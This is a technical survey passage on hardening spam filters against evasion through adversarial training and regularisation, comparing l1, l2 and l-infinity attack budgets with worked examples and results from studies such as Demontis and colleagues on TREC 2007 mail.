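These tests provide little evidence about the choice of norm. The main attack depends on the l2 size of the change, so it is a dense attack. Li and colleagues also tried an l1 cost and a quadratic cost, and RAD withstood both, but they used presence features, for which both costs count the edited words. In another test, the operator assumed the exponential cost and the spammer had a quadratic one, but both costs still depended only on the number of edits.

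In another test, Li and colleagues used a model of people's edits as the attack in RAD. The edits came from an earlier experiment in which people rewrote ten spam and phishing emails to get them past an SVM filter. The retrained filter resisted the real edits better than the ordinary filter did. The people were much less effective than the computed attacks, which suggests that an operator who trains against the best possible attack may be preparing for a stronger opponent than most spammers.

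### Attacking only the spam near the boundary

Liu, Yang and Hu (2018), in *Adversarial Detection with Model Interpretation*, saved work by attacking only the spam that the filter was least sure about. They classified accounts rather than emails, using 41,499 Twitter users with 28 features each and 16,941 Yelp reviewers with 16. They hardened logistic regression, an SVM, a random forest, a neural network and an ensemble. In the l2 tests, they attacked 4% to 9% of the spammers, depending on the filter, choosing those closest to being classified as normal.

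For each of these accounts, they generate artificial accounts with slightly different features and record how the filter classifies them. They then fit a simple linear model, called a local explanation, to the results. Its weights show which changes would make the account look more normal. This works even for a random forest, which has no gradient. They retrain the filter with equal weight on the original data and the attacked accounts.

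Liu and colleagues limit attacks under both norms. Their l2 limit treats all features alike, while their l1 limit weights changes to each feature separately, as Lowd and Meek's did. With a linear explanation, the l1 attack therefore changes a single feature. A second l1 attack uses a smooth, nonlinear explanation and spreads its changes over more features.

The cost of changing each feature is estimated from spammers' behaviour. If the spammers near the decision boundary differ from other spammers in the direction of normal users, the feature is presumably easy to change, and a larger difference gives a lower cost. If they differ in the opposite direction, the attack is not allowed to change that feature. In the speed at which accounts follow new users, the spammers near the boundary were about 85% of the way from other spammers to normal users, and nearly every sparse attack on the Twitter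 filters changed this feature. The method assumes that these spammers had adapted to avoid detection, but some may simply have been less active.

To see how much the direction of the attack matters, Liu and colleagues also took their l2 attack and rescaled it to the same l1 cost as the others. They then tested each retrained filter against all three attacks. The table gives the average share of attacked spam accounts caught by the five types of filter, with Twitter first and Yelp second:

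| Attack used for training | Tested on rescaled l2 attack | Tested on l1 attack, linear explanation | Tested on l1 attack, smooth explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaled l2 | 96% / 95% | 43% / 69% | 59% / 73% |
| l1, linear explanation | 91% / 93% | 79% / 85% | 81% / 86% |
| l1, smooth explanation | 95% / 96% | 74% / 86% | 81% / 87% |

Training on the dense attack left the Twitter filters exposed to the sparse one, while training on either l1 attack protected them reasonably well against all three. The comparison favours l1, however, because every attack uses the same l1 budget. The rescaled dense attack uses much of this budget on features that count heavily towards it but do little for the spammer, so it is easy to catch.

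On unaltered accounts, most retrained filters caught more spammers but also flagged more normal users. Logistic regression on Twitter, for example, caught 91.4% of spammers after l2 training and 91.5% after l1 training, up from 88.9%, but its precision fell from 91.0% to 86.7% with l2 and 86.9% with l1. Liu and colleagues report that l1 training raised recall and F1, a score that combines precision and recall, more than l2 training did. Recall was higher with l1 in eight of the ten comparisons and F1 in seven, but the two F1 scores differed by at most 1.1 percentage points except for the Yelp neural network, which reached 92.7% with l1 training and 88.7% with l2.

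An operator who doesn't know which kind of spammer to expect could train the filter on both l1 and l2 attacks. *EAD* (2017) reports that training on both together made image classifiers more robust.

### Why l1 training is less stable

A sparse attack on a linear filter depends on which weight is largest, and a tiny update to the filter can change which one that is. Suppose two words have weights of 1.51 and 1.50. With an l1 limit of 1 and no limits on the feature values, the best attack puts the whole change on the first word. If an update swaps the two weights, the best attack puts it all on the second word, and the l2 distance between the old and new attacks is 1.41. With an l2 limit of 1, the same swap moves the best attack by only about 0.007. Successive updates under l1 can therefore train on quite different messages even when the filter has hardly changed.

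For a linear filter, this slows training but doesn't prevent it from converging, because the robust loss is still convex. The operator can also avoid generating evasion messages, since the worst-case loss has a formula. Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, use the formula to build faster solvers. With the usual method of attacking and then updating, the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√k after k steps. Their basic method improves this to 1/k, and an accelerated version to 1/k². Ignoring constants, the errors after 10,000 steps would be 1/100, 1/10,000 and 1/100,000,000.

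The improvement comes from adding a variable, s, for the most that an attack can lower the score. The solver minimises a smooth loss with every score reduced by s. After each step, it moves the weights and s to the nearest values at which s is at least ε times the dual norm of the weights. In a regression on the genomes of 504 lines of wheat, a related solver finished in under five minutes, while a general-purpose solver had not finished after a day.

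Ribeiro and colleagues work out the correction step for l2 and l-infinity attacks but not for l1. Their formulation still covers l1, where s would have to be at least ε times the largest absolute weight. It assumes that the attacker can alter every message, so adapting it to a spam filter would require subtracting s only from the scores of spam.

Neural filters have no such formula, and running a thorough attack at every update takes a lot of computation. An attack with only one gradient step is faster, but training on it can lead to catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to resist that attack but not stronger ones. Adding random noise to the attacks helps and requires no extra computation, though *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) notes that this also fails when the attacks are allowed to make larger changes.

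*Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2025) studied image attacks that limit the number of changed pixels, much as a spammer might limit the number of edited words. A network trained with a one-step attack classified 77.5% of unaltered images correctly and 90.4% of images altered by the same attack. It got none right against a stronger attack with the same limit of 20 pixels. Higher accuracy on attacked inputs than on clean ones is therefore a warning sign. Training with a 20-step attack instead raised accuracy against the stronger attack to 36.2%.

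The one-step attack failed because it chose the wrong pixels, so making the same changes larger or smaller didn't help. Zhong and colleagues improved one-step training by softening the labels and balancing the losses on clean and attacked images, which makes the training loss change more smoothly. They also describe earlier work on l1 budgets, in which researchers attributed catastrophic overfitting to training attacks that changed too few features. To fix this, those researchers generated l1 attacks with Euclidean steps instead of picking a few coordinates at a time.

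*Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares two attacks on image classifiers, one with an l1 limit and one with a norm very close to l1, and finds that the number of pixels they change depends on the algorithm as well as the norm. An operator who wants to train a filter against spammers who make few edits should therefore count the edits in the generated messages.

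*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) stabilizes training differently, by adjusting the norm according to how concentrated the gradient is. This prevented catastrophic overfitting in its image tests. In a spam filter, however, the norm determines which kind of spammer the filter is trained to resist, and this method would choose the norm to keep training stable.

### Signs that the retraining has failed

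Training on stale attacks is the easiest failure to miss, because the filter blocks every stored copy while a fresh attack still gets through. The operator can detect this only by attacking the final filter again, preferably with a different method from the one used in training. Liu and colleagues warn that a high detection rate in their own tables doesn't necessarily mean a good defence when the training and test attacks come from the same source.

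Weak attacks also give false confidence when the search gets stuck. The training loop stops because the search finds no new evasion messages, and the filter looks secure. Li and Vorobeychik point out that such a search underestimates what a real attacker could do. The operator should rerun it with more steps, more restarts and different starting points. If the share of spam blocked falls noticeably, the original search was too weak.

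Some altered messages may no longer work as spam. If the budget is at least as large as the distance from a spam message to the nearest ham message, the attack can turn the spam into an exact copy of the ham. The training set then contains the same feature vector with both labels, so the filter must either block that kind of ham or let the spam through. Checking the distance to the nearest ham message reveals the worst cases. For their comparison with another defence, Liu and colleagues set most of their l2 budgets at 10% of the average distance to the nearest normal account on Twitter and 30% on Yelp. Even a budget smaller than the distance to the nearest ham message can produce an unreadable advertisement, so someone also has to turn a sample of the vectors back into messages and read them.

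The added copies can also make spam far outnumber ham. If 1,000 spam messages gain ten copies each and the training set has 1,000 ham messages, the ratio is 11 to 1. Repeating every spam message 11 times would raise logistic regression's scores by about ln 11, or 2.4, for all mail, so the filter would block more ham without learning anything about evasion. This problem shows up as a rising false positive rate on unaltered ham. Raising the threshold can correct a uniform shift without removing any copies. Li and colleagues reduce the number of copies by grouping similar spam messages and attacking only the centre of each group, which shortened the running time on the Enron data and left accuracy fairly stable.

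## Why the attack's norm decides which weights are penalised

In the formula for a linear filter's robust loss, the attacker's budget appears as a penalty on the weights.

### The robust hinge loss

The dual norm of w is the largest value that w·δ can take when the change δ has size 1 or less:

‖w‖∗ = max { w·δ : ‖δ‖ ≤ 1 }

A norm budget that permits δ also permits −δ, so a change of size ε can lower the score by at most ε‖w‖∗.

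The worst permitted version of a spam message is the one with the lowest score, so the robust hinge loss is

max(0, 1 − g(x) + ε‖w‖∗)

The senders of ham aren't trying to evade the filter, so ham keeps its ordinary loss. Over the whole training set, the operator minimises

Σ over ham of max(0, 1 + g(x)) + Σ over spam of max(0, 1 − g(x) + ε‖w‖∗)

*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Zachariah and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version that covers the usual convex losses. For example, the robust logistic loss on a spam message is ln(1 + exp(−g(x) + ε‖w‖∗)).

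An l1 attack therefore penalises the largest absolute weight, an l2 attack the Euclidean length of the weights, and an l-infinity attack the sum of their absolute values. To see the difference, take the spam message that contains all four words of the four-word filter and spread the same total weight of 6 in three ways. With a bias of −2.5, the message always scores 3.5 before the attack and has a hinge loss of 0. With a budget of 1, the robust losses are:

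| Weights | l1 attack | l2 attack | l-infinity attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 0, 0, 0) | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| (3, 1, 1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.96 | 3.5 |
| (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5) | 0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

Spreading the weight evenly across the four words helps most against the l1 attack and somewhat against the l2 attack. It makes no difference against the l-infinity attack, which removes all four words whatever their weights.

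The same pattern appears in the training updates. If a spam message has a positive robust loss, a gradient step adds a small multiple of the attacked message, x + δ, to the weights, whereas ordinary training would add a multiple of x. The δ term pulls each weight toward zero in proportion to how far the attacker has changed that feature. An l1 attack changes only the feature with the largest weight, so it pulls only on that weight. An l2 attack pulls on every weight in proportion to its size. An l-infinity attack pulls on all nonzero weights equally, so a small weight with little evidence behind it ends up at zero.

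### A shared budget gives an ordinary SVM

Adversarial training puts the penalty ε‖w‖∗ inside the loss on each spam message, whereas a regulariser is added once, outside the losses. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2009), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, found conditions under which the two give the same filter.

Their attacker has a single budget, c, to divide among all the training messages, ham included. The sizes of the changes to the individual messages may add up to no more than c. Suppose also that the training set is non-separable, which means that no linear filter classifies every message in it correctly. Minimising the worst total hinge loss is then the same as minimising

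c‖w‖∗ + Σ over all messages of max(0, 1 − y·g(x))

In the proof, if the attacker spends cᵢ on message i, the loss on that message rises by at most cᵢ‖w‖∗, so the total loss rises by at most c‖w‖∗. The attacker can reach this maximum by spending the whole budget c on one misclassified message, because its hinge loss is already above 1 and any further fall in y·g(x) raises the loss by the same amount. Such a message always exists because the data are non-separable, which means every filter misclassifies at least one message.

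With separable data, a filter may give every message a score well beyond 1 in the right direction. The attacker must then use part of the budget to lower a message's score to 1, where its loss starts to rise, so the formula overstates the damage. The formula is also only an upper bound if the attacker can alter spam but not ham, because a filter that makes all its mistakes on ham may give every spam message a score of at least 1.

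Under an l2 budget, the theorem gives an SVM with the l2 norm of w as its regulariser. The standard SVM uses the squared norm, but Xu and colleagues note that the two are equivalent once the strength of the penalty is adjusted. An l1 budget leads to an l-infinity regulariser, and an l-infinity budget leads to an l1 regulariser. Demontis and colleagues, who also tested these SVMs on spam, use the theorem to explain why keeping weights even, as older work advised, is the right defence if the attacker is limited in how many words they can change.

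The theorem also suggests a way to set the strength of the regulariser, which operators usually choose by trial and error on held-out data. The penalty is proportional to the total budget c, so an operator unsure of c can use its expected value. If totals of 100 and 300 word edits seem equally likely, c should be 200.

Xu and colleagues prove the result for any bounded set of changes that is symmetric, meaning that it contains −δ whenever it contains δ. The penalty is the largest value of w·δ over the set. Their example is photographs taken under varying light, which makes all the pixels of a picture brighter or darker by nearly the same amount. A uniform change moves the score in proportion to the sum of the weights. Positive and negative weights can therefore cancel out, and the penalty falls mainly on that sum.

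A spammer who only adds words doesn't fit this symmetric form, but the formula for a single spam message still works if the maximum covers only the permitted changes. Under an l1 budget, the penalty is ε times the absolute value of the most negative weight.

Xu and colleagues extend their theorem to SVMs with curved boundaries by measuring the changes in a transformed feature space. *Comment on "Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines"* (Forghani and Sadoghi, 2013) gives a counterexample to a theorem in Xu and colleagues' paper that relates robustness in the transformed space to robustness in the original one. The proof for linear filters doesn't use that theorem.

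### A separate budget for each message

A spammer who sends a thousand messages can change a few words in each one, so adversarial training gives each spam message its own limit ε rather than one limit shared across all of them. The penalty therefore stays inside the loss, and the formula is exact whether or not the data are separable.

Under this arrangement, a spam message contributes to the penalty only if its score is below 1 + ε‖w‖∗. Suppose there are 1,000 spam messages, the heaviest weight is 0.5 and the l1 budget is 2, so an attack lowers each score by 1. Suppose also that 900 of the messages score at least 2 and the other 100 score below 1. The 900 still have no loss after the attack, while the loss on each of the other 100 rises by exactly 1, adding 100 to the total. An outside regulariser with c set to the sum of the budgets, 2,000, would add 1,000. In an earlier version of their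 paper, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) warn that replacing a shared budget with separate ones can multiply the penalty by the number of training messages, and they call the result overly conservative. That is a fair objection if the changes are random noise, which is unlikely to affect every message in the worst way. The objection is weaker for spam, because spammers alter their messages on purpose.

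The per-message penalty also weakens as the filter improves. Suppose a filter classifies all the ham correctly and keeps every spam score above zero even after the worst attack. Doubling its weights and bias doubles both the scores and the damage from the attack, so the margin left after the attack also doubles. If the operator keeps scaling the filter up, the robust loss falls to zero. Adversarial training then limits the relative sizes of the weights but not their overall size, whereas a regulariser keeps shrinking them. The operator may therefore still need a regulariser to guard against chance patterns in the training mail.

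### The same penalty in linear regression

Linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a class, shows more clearly how a penalty inside the loss behaves. If the attacker can change each input by up to ε, Ribeiro and colleagues show that the robust squared error on one example is

(|y − w·x| + ε‖w‖∗)²

Adversarial training resembles lasso and ridge regression, two standard methods that add a penalty outside the loss. Lasso penalises ‖w‖₁, and ridge regression penalises the squared l2 norm. On data from 442 diabetes patients with ten variables each, l-infinity training and lasso gave almost identical weights across a wide range of penalty strengths. The weights from l2 training and ridge regression were also very similar, except that l2 training set every weight to exactly zero once the budget was large enough. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that l-infinity training matches lasso for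 some penalty strength if the outputs are positive, the features are centred on zero and the weights are small enough.

The methods differ more when there are more features than training examples, as can easily happen with text. Many sets of weights then fit the training data perfectly. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that, if no training input is a linear combination of the others, adversarial training yields the perfect fit with the smallest dual norm for every budget up to a certain threshold. Lasso and ridge regression only approach such a fit as their penalty shrinks to zero.

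A single example shows the jump. Let y = 1, let x have Euclidean length 1, and write the weights as w = ax. Under an l2 attack, the robust error is the square of |1 − a| + ε|a|. This is smallest at a = 1, a perfect fit, when ε is below 1, and at a = 0 when ε is above 1. Ridge regression with penalty strength λ instead gives a = 1/(1 + λ), which shrinks gradually as λ grows and never reaches zero.

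The theorem covers any norm, so training on l1 attacks with a small budget would produce the perfect fit whose largest weight is as small as possible, but the experiments concentrate on l2 and l-infinity. If the weights have the smallest l2 norm and the test attack is l-infinity, the paper's upper bound on the extra error grows with the square root of the number of features. A model with many features may therefore be vulnerable to attacks under a norm it wasn't trained against.

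### Five features, three different filters

The three penalties lead to quite different filters on the same data. Suppose a filter uses five independent, normally distributed features, each with a variance of 1. Their averages are μ = (2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) for spam and −μ for ham, and half of the mail is spam. Without an attacker, the best weights are proportional to μ, so the first feature gets four times the weight of each of the others.

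Now let an attacker change any message, spam or ham, by up to ε. With a bias of zero, the scores of spam messages have an average of w·μ and a standard deviation of ‖w‖₂, and the attack takes ε‖w‖∗ off each score. The share of errors depends on how many standard deviations the average still lies above zero:

(w·μ − ε‖w‖∗) / ‖w‖₂

The best filter maximises this ratio. By the definition of the dual norm, the numerator equals the smallest value of w·(μ − z) over all shifts z of size up to ε. For any fixed shift, the best weights are proportional to μ − z, and the ratio is then the length ‖μ − z‖₂. The attacker minimises this length by picking the shift closest to μ, which is the projection of μ onto the budget ball (the set of all permitted shifts). The best weights are therefore proportional to what is left of μ after subtracting this projection. A standard minimax theorem shows that the result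 is the same whether the weights or the shift are chosen first.

*Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, 2020) states this result for any convex, symmetric set of allowed changes, simplifying an earlier theorem by Bhagoji and colleagues. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) derives the l-infinity case in the same way and proves that no nonlinear filter can do better on such data.

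The shape of the ball determines what the projection removes:

- **l1:** The projection takes the budget from the largest averages first. It clips every average at a common level t, chosen so that the clipped-off amounts add up to ε.
- **l2:** The projection points in the same direction as μ. All the averages shrink by the same proportion, to 1 − ε/‖μ‖₂ of their original size.
- **l-infinity:** The projection takes ε off every average. Averages smaller than ε drop to zero.

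| Attack | Budget | First weight | Each other weight | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 4 |
| l1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| l1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| l2 | 1 | 1.11 | 0.28 | 4 |
| l-infinity | 0.25 | 1.75 | 0.25 | 7 |
| l-infinity | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | none |

An l1 budget of 1.5 removes the first feature's advantage over the other four, so the best filter has five equal weights. Larger l1 budgets weaken all five features equally, so the weights stay equal until the budget reaches 4, when the features no longer separate spam from ham. An l-infinity budget of 0.5 removes the four weak features but weakens the first by only a quarter. The best filter then relies on the first feature alone, which is the one an l1 attacker would target.

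Training against the l2 attack multiplies all the weights by the same number, which doesn't change any decision when the bias is zero. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) shows that decisions do change if one class is more common than the other. If two thirds of the mail is spam, as in the TREC 2007 collection, the best ordinary filter blocks a message when μ·x is above −0.35. With an l2 budget of 1, the threshold moves to −0.63. The filter favours the more common class more strongly because the attack weakens the evidence from the features.

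In this model, the attacker can alter ham as well as spam. If it could alter only spam, half of each shift would have the same effect as moving both classes, and a lower threshold would make up for the other half. Training would therefore need twice the budget to produce the same weights, so five equal weights would require an l1 budget of 3.

How much an attack damages the best filter depends on how the evidence is spread across the features. Dan and colleagues compare two sets of data that are equally easy to classify without an attacker. Each has 100 features. In the first set, every feature has an average of 0.6, while in the second, one feature has an average of 6 and the rest average zero. An l-infinity budget of 0.6 reduces every filter on the first set to guessing but hardly affects the best filter on the second. Projecting the averages onto the l1 ball shows that an l1 budget of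 6 instead wipes out the single strong feature and takes only 0.06 off each of the 100 weak ones.

### Correlated features

The l2 attack leaves the ordinary filter unchanged only because the five features are independent and equally variable. In general, the best weights are Σ⁻¹(μ − z), where Σ is the covariance matrix and z is the point of the budget ball closest to μ in Mahalanobis distance. Solving this for an l2 budget gives weights proportional to

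(Σ + κI)⁻¹μ

where I is the identity matrix and κ is a number that grows with the budget. With no attacker, κ is zero. If Σ is the identity matrix, κ only rescales the weights, as in the five-feature example. Otherwise it changes their direction.

Suppose two features have averages of 1 and 0.5 in spam, variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. Without an attack, the best weights are about (1.67, −0.83). The second weight is negative, even though the second feature is higher in spam, because the filter uses that feature to cancel some of the random variation in the first. An l2 attacker can exploit this by lowering the first feature and raising the second. Against an l2 budget of 0.375, the best weights are (0.625, 0), and with a larger budget the second weight becomes positive. Words in real mail often occur together, so training on attacks that change many features at once can change which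 words a filter relies on, even when spam and ham are equally common.

### Word flips move the penalty from l-infinity toward l1

The l1 results so far assume features without bounds. With presence features and a limit of k flips, the best attack flips the k features with the largest usable weights. A positive weight is usable if its word is in the message, and a negative one if its word is missing. The robust hinge loss on a spam message is therefore

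max(0, 1 − g(x) + the sum of the k largest usable absolute weights)

With k = 1, the penalty is the largest usable weight, much like an l-infinity regulariser. Once k reaches the number of usable weights, the penalty is their sum, much like an l1 regulariser. In the four-word filter, the message contains all the words and every weight is positive, so all four are usable:

| Words the spammer may delete | Fall in score, weights (3, 1, 1, 1) | Fall in score, weights (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5) |
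|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 |

The advantage of even weights shrinks with each additional word the spammer deletes and disappears at four. With a budget of 4, the formula for unbounded features, ε‖w‖∞, would give a fall of 12 for the uneven filter, twice what the spammer can achieve by deleting words. An operator who used this formula would penalise the heaviest weight too strongly.

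To get a regulariser that applies to the whole filter, the operator can ignore which weights are usable and allow any change that moves each feature by at most 1 and all features by at most k in total. This set of changes is bounded and symmetric, so the general theorem of Xu and colleagues applies, and the penalty is the sum of the k largest absolute weights. This penalty equals the l-infinity norm of the weights when k = 1 and their l1 norm when k is the number of features.

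The reversal also appears in the best filter for the five-feature data. Suppose the attacker may change each feature by at most 0.5 and all of them together by at most 0.5k, which is enough to change k features fully. The projection takes 0.5 off the first average and divides the rest of the budget equally among the other four. The first weight is then 1.5 at every k, while each of the other four falls from 0.5 at k = 1 to 0.375, 0.25, 0.125 and finally zero at k = 5. The first weight is therefore 3, 4, 6 and 12 times as large as each of the others for k = 1 to 4, compared with 4 times without an attacker. So the best filter spreads its weight more evenly than the ordinary one at k = 1, equally evenly at k = 2, and less evenly from k = 3, even though the operator is counting changed features in every case.

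Whether k is small depends on the number of usable weights and how similar they are in size. In Lowd and Meek's logistic filter, a spammer who can query the filter needs only nine words to evade it. A limit of nine keeps the penalty on a few very heavy weights, while a limit of 149 spreads it over many more.

A message contains only a small part of the filter's vocabulary, so the spammer can add nearly any ham word but can delete only the spam words already there. A heavy ham weight therefore raises the robust loss on almost every spam message close enough to the boundary, while a heavy spam weight raises it only on messages containing that word. So training against word edits should penalise heavy ham weights more than equally heavy spam weights, even though adding a word and deleting one use the same amount of the budget.

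## Which words the hardened filter relies on: measurements on spam data

If the theory holds for real mail, an l-infinity regulariser should make a filter hard to evade with a few word edits, because it spreads the weight over many words. Demontis and colleagues tested this by training five SVMs on the same messages. Demontis's doctoral thesis, *Securing Machine Learning against Adversarial Attacks* (2018), also describes the experiment.

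### Five SVMs on TREC 2007 mail

Demontis and colleagues built a vocabulary from the first 5,000 emails in the TREC 2007 collection. They kept the 200 words with the highest information gain, which measures how much a word's presence or absence reduces uncertainty about whether a message is spam. They then drew 500 spam and 500 legitimate messages at random, trained the filters on half and tested them on the other half. They did this five times and averaged the results.

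The simulated spammer knew each filter exactly and could add or delete any of the 200 words, with each change counting as one edit. Demontis and colleagues attacked every spam message in the test set with limits of up to 40 edits per message and measured the AUC up to a 10% false positive rate.

All five filters used the hinge loss and differed only in the regulariser. Three used the l2, l-infinity and l1 norms. The fourth used the elastic net, which mixes the l1 norm with the squared l2 norm, and the fifth used a new "octagonal" regulariser, which mixes the l1 and l-infinity norms. Two measures describe the resulting weights: S, the share of words with zero weight, and the evenness ratio, E = ‖w‖₁ / (d·‖w‖∞). Together they also give the approximate number of words in use and the heaviest word's share of the total absolute weight, which is 1/(d·E):

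| Regulariser | Zero weights (S) | Evenness (E) | Words in use, out of 200 | Heaviest word's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l2 (standard SVM) | 0% | 37% | 200 | 1.4% |
| l-infinity | 4% | 96% | 192 | 0.5% |
| l1 | 86% | 4% | 28 | 13% |
| Elastic net | 67% | 6% | 66 | 8% |
| Octagonal | 12% | 88% | 176 | 0.6% |

The l-infinity SVM was the most secure, as its AUC fell most slowly when the spammer edited more words. Demontis concludes that such filters can be drastically more secure than the standard SVM against sparse attacks. The octagonal SVM was also reasonably secure.

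S and E can never add up to more than 100%, because a zero weight adds nothing to the sum in E and every other weight adds at most as much as the heaviest. They total 100% only if all the nonzero weights have the same absolute size. The l-infinity and octagonal SVMs both reach this total to the nearest percentage point. These two filters essentially count the spam words in a message, subtract the number of ham words and compare the result with a threshold. The spammer gains the same amount from every useful edit, so no word is especially valuable to find.

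The l-infinity regulariser produces this pattern because it penalises only the largest weight. If one word already has a weight of 0.5, raising another from 0.1 to 0.5 adds nothing to the penalty, so training raises it whenever doing so lowers the loss at all. Under a strong penalty, most of the weights end up at the same small maximum, and a word that is weak evidence of spam can count as much as one that is strong evidence. Choosing the 200 most informative words beforehand probably limited the harm here, because a filter that used its whole vocabulary would count many more weak words.

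The l1 SVM relied on only about 28 words, whose average weight was less than a third of the heaviest. Changing its heaviest word affects the same share of the total weight as changing 24 words in the l-infinity SVM. Wang, Liu and Chawla (2014) still recommend sparse weights against sparse attacks, the opposite of what Demontis and colleagues advise.

### A compromise between few words and even weights

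Sparse weights save work, because the filter doesn't have to look for words with zero weight. Demontis and colleagues had phones and embedded devices in mind, where processing time and memory are limited. They designed the octagonal regulariser to keep some of this saving without giving up much security:

(1 − ρ)‖w‖₁ + ρ‖w‖∞

The operator chooses ρ between 0 and 1. A value near 0 gives sparse weights, and a value near 1 gives even ones.

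With two features, the weights with a penalty of exactly 1 form an octagon. At ρ = 0.5, its corners include (1, 0), where the filter uses one word, and (2/3, 2/3), where it uses both equally. Training often settles at a corner because moving away in either direction raises the penalty sharply. The l1 norm has corners only where one weight is zero, and the l-infinity norm only where both weights have the same absolute value.

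With more features, each unit of the heaviest weight adds 1 to the penalty, and each unit of any other weight adds 1 − ρ until it equals the heaviest. A word gets a weight of zero if its evidence doesn't justify the smaller penalty. The other weights tend to rise to match the heaviest, so the filter uses fewer words but gives them similar weights.

The general theorem of Xu and colleagues also shows that the octagonal regulariser guards against a mixture of l-infinity and l1 attacks. With a total budget of c, the attacker can change every feature by up to (1 − ρ)c and then distribute a further ρc of change among any of the features.

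The octagonal SVM ignored a much larger share of the features on the malicious PDF files than on spam. On the PDF files, it ignored 69% of the 114 keywords and had an evenness of 29%, so it gave nearly equal weights to the remaining 35 or so. On spam, it still used 176 of the 200 words.

Part of this difference probably comes from how the filters were tuned. Demontis and colleagues chose the strength of each regulariser, and the value of ρ, by cross-validation on the training messages. Instead of maximising the AUC alone, they maximised

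AUC + αE + βS

For the PDF files, α and β were both 0.1, so any filter whose nonzero weights are all equal gets the same bonus of 0.1, however many features it uses. For spam, α was raised to 0.2 to favour more secure filters. With this setting, a filter that gives equal weight to all 200 words gets a bonus of 0.2, while one that gives equal weight to only 20 words gets 0.11. The second filter would need an AUC more than 0.09 higher to be chosen, so the tuning strongly favoured filters that keep most of the words.

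The evenness figures are therefore partly a result of tuning that rewarded evenness. The large differences between the l1 and l-infinity SVMs fit what the two penalties should do, but the exact values might change if the operator tuned for clean accuracy alone.

### How far the results apply to adversarial training

None of the five filters was trained on evasion messages. The results apply to adversarial training only through the theorem that training against an attack budget is equivalent to regularisation, and the experiment doesn't meet all of the theorem's conditions. The spammer in the test had a separate budget for each spam message instead of a shared one, and didn't alter the ham. With 500 training messages and 200 words, the training data may also have been separable, while the theorem assumes non-separable data.

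One way to account for attacks that alter only spam is to weight errors on spam and ham differently in training. Demontis reports that this improved security only slightly.

The presence features create another mismatch, because none of the five regularisers has the same form as the exact penalty for word edits. The l-infinity regulariser comes closest when the spammer can make only one edit, yet the l-infinity SVM was also the most secure against many more edits. This result supports using l-infinity regularisation against word edits, but it does not show whether a filter retrained on generated spam would end up with similar weights.

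### When the attack is dense

The spam experiment used only sparse attacks. For dense attacks, the evidence comes from the handwritten 9 that Demontis and colleagues altered to look like an 8 to the filter. They applied a sparse and a dense attack to the same five kinds of SVM. A positive score means that the filter still recognised the 9:

| Regulariser | Score after the sparse attack | Score after the dense attack |
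|---|---|---|
| l2 (standard SVM) | −0.19 | 0.24 |
| l-infinity | 1.1 | −0.84 |
| l1 | −4.2 | −0.083 |
| Elastic net | −0.68 | 1.8 |
| Octagonal | 0.032 | −0.11 |

No filter was robust to both attacks. The l-infinity and octagonal SVMs held up against the sparse attack, and the standard SVM and the elastic net held up against the dense one. Evenly spread weights help less against a dense attack because the attacker can exploit all of them together. The Euclidean length of the weights determines the damage from an l2 attack, and if all 784 pixels had weights of the same size, that length would be 28 times the size of a single weight.

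The theory doesn't explain why the elastic net did so much better than the standard SVM, whose regulariser matches an l2 attack. The test used only one image, so the elastic net may simply have given the original 9 a higher score, which the attack then had to lower further. Demontis recommends the standard SVM as a good compromise when dense attacks are more likely, and the elastic net if the filter also needs sparse weights.

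### Selecting words by simulating attacks

A regulariser controls how much weight each word gets, but the operator can also choose which words the filter may use. The usual methods keep the words that give the highest accuracy on unaltered mail, and several earlier studies found that this can make a filter easier to evade. For example, if two words nearly always occur together in spam, the second adds almost nothing to accuracy, so the usual methods drop it. A filter that used both would force the spammer to disguise both.

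Zhang and colleagues therefore included security in the selection. For a chosen number of words, m, their method looks for the set θ that maximises

G(θ) + λS(θ)

G is accuracy on unaltered messages, and S is the smallest number of edits that gets a spam message past the filter, averaged over spam messages. S is not the share of zero weights here. The constant λ sets how much accuracy the operator will give up for security.

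The search starts with no words. At each step, it tries adding each remaining word, trains a linear SVM on the enlarged set, attacks it and estimates G and S by cross-validation. It then divides each S by the highest value any candidate reached in that step, so that λ has the same effect for small and large sets, and keeps the word with the highest G + λS. With λ = 0.5, if the spammer must make 10 edits against the candidate with the highest S and 9.8 against another, the difference counts as much as one percentage point of accuracy.

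Selecting words this way takes a lot of computation. Growing the set from one word to 499, out of a vocabulary of 500, means comparing about 125,000 sets, and five-fold cross-validation trains at least five filters for each. Zhang and colleagues point out that operators can usually select features offline, where the extra time may not matter.

They chose the largest λ that lowered the true positive rate on unaltered mail by at most 1%, with the false positive rate fixed at 1%. With a larger λ, the filter would use words that classify ordinary mail badly, and detection would collapse after a few edits if λ were smaller. They tried 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 in cross-validation on the training set and chose 0.5. For PDF files they used 0.9.

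The spam test also used TREC 2007 mail. Zhang and colleagues extracted more than 20,000 words from the first 5,000 emails and kept the 500 with the highest information gain. In each of five runs, they drew 2,500 spam and 2,500 ham messages from the rest of the collection and split them into training and test sets of 2,500 messages each. They compared their method with ordinary accuracy-based feature selection, using sets of 100, 200, 300 and 400 words.

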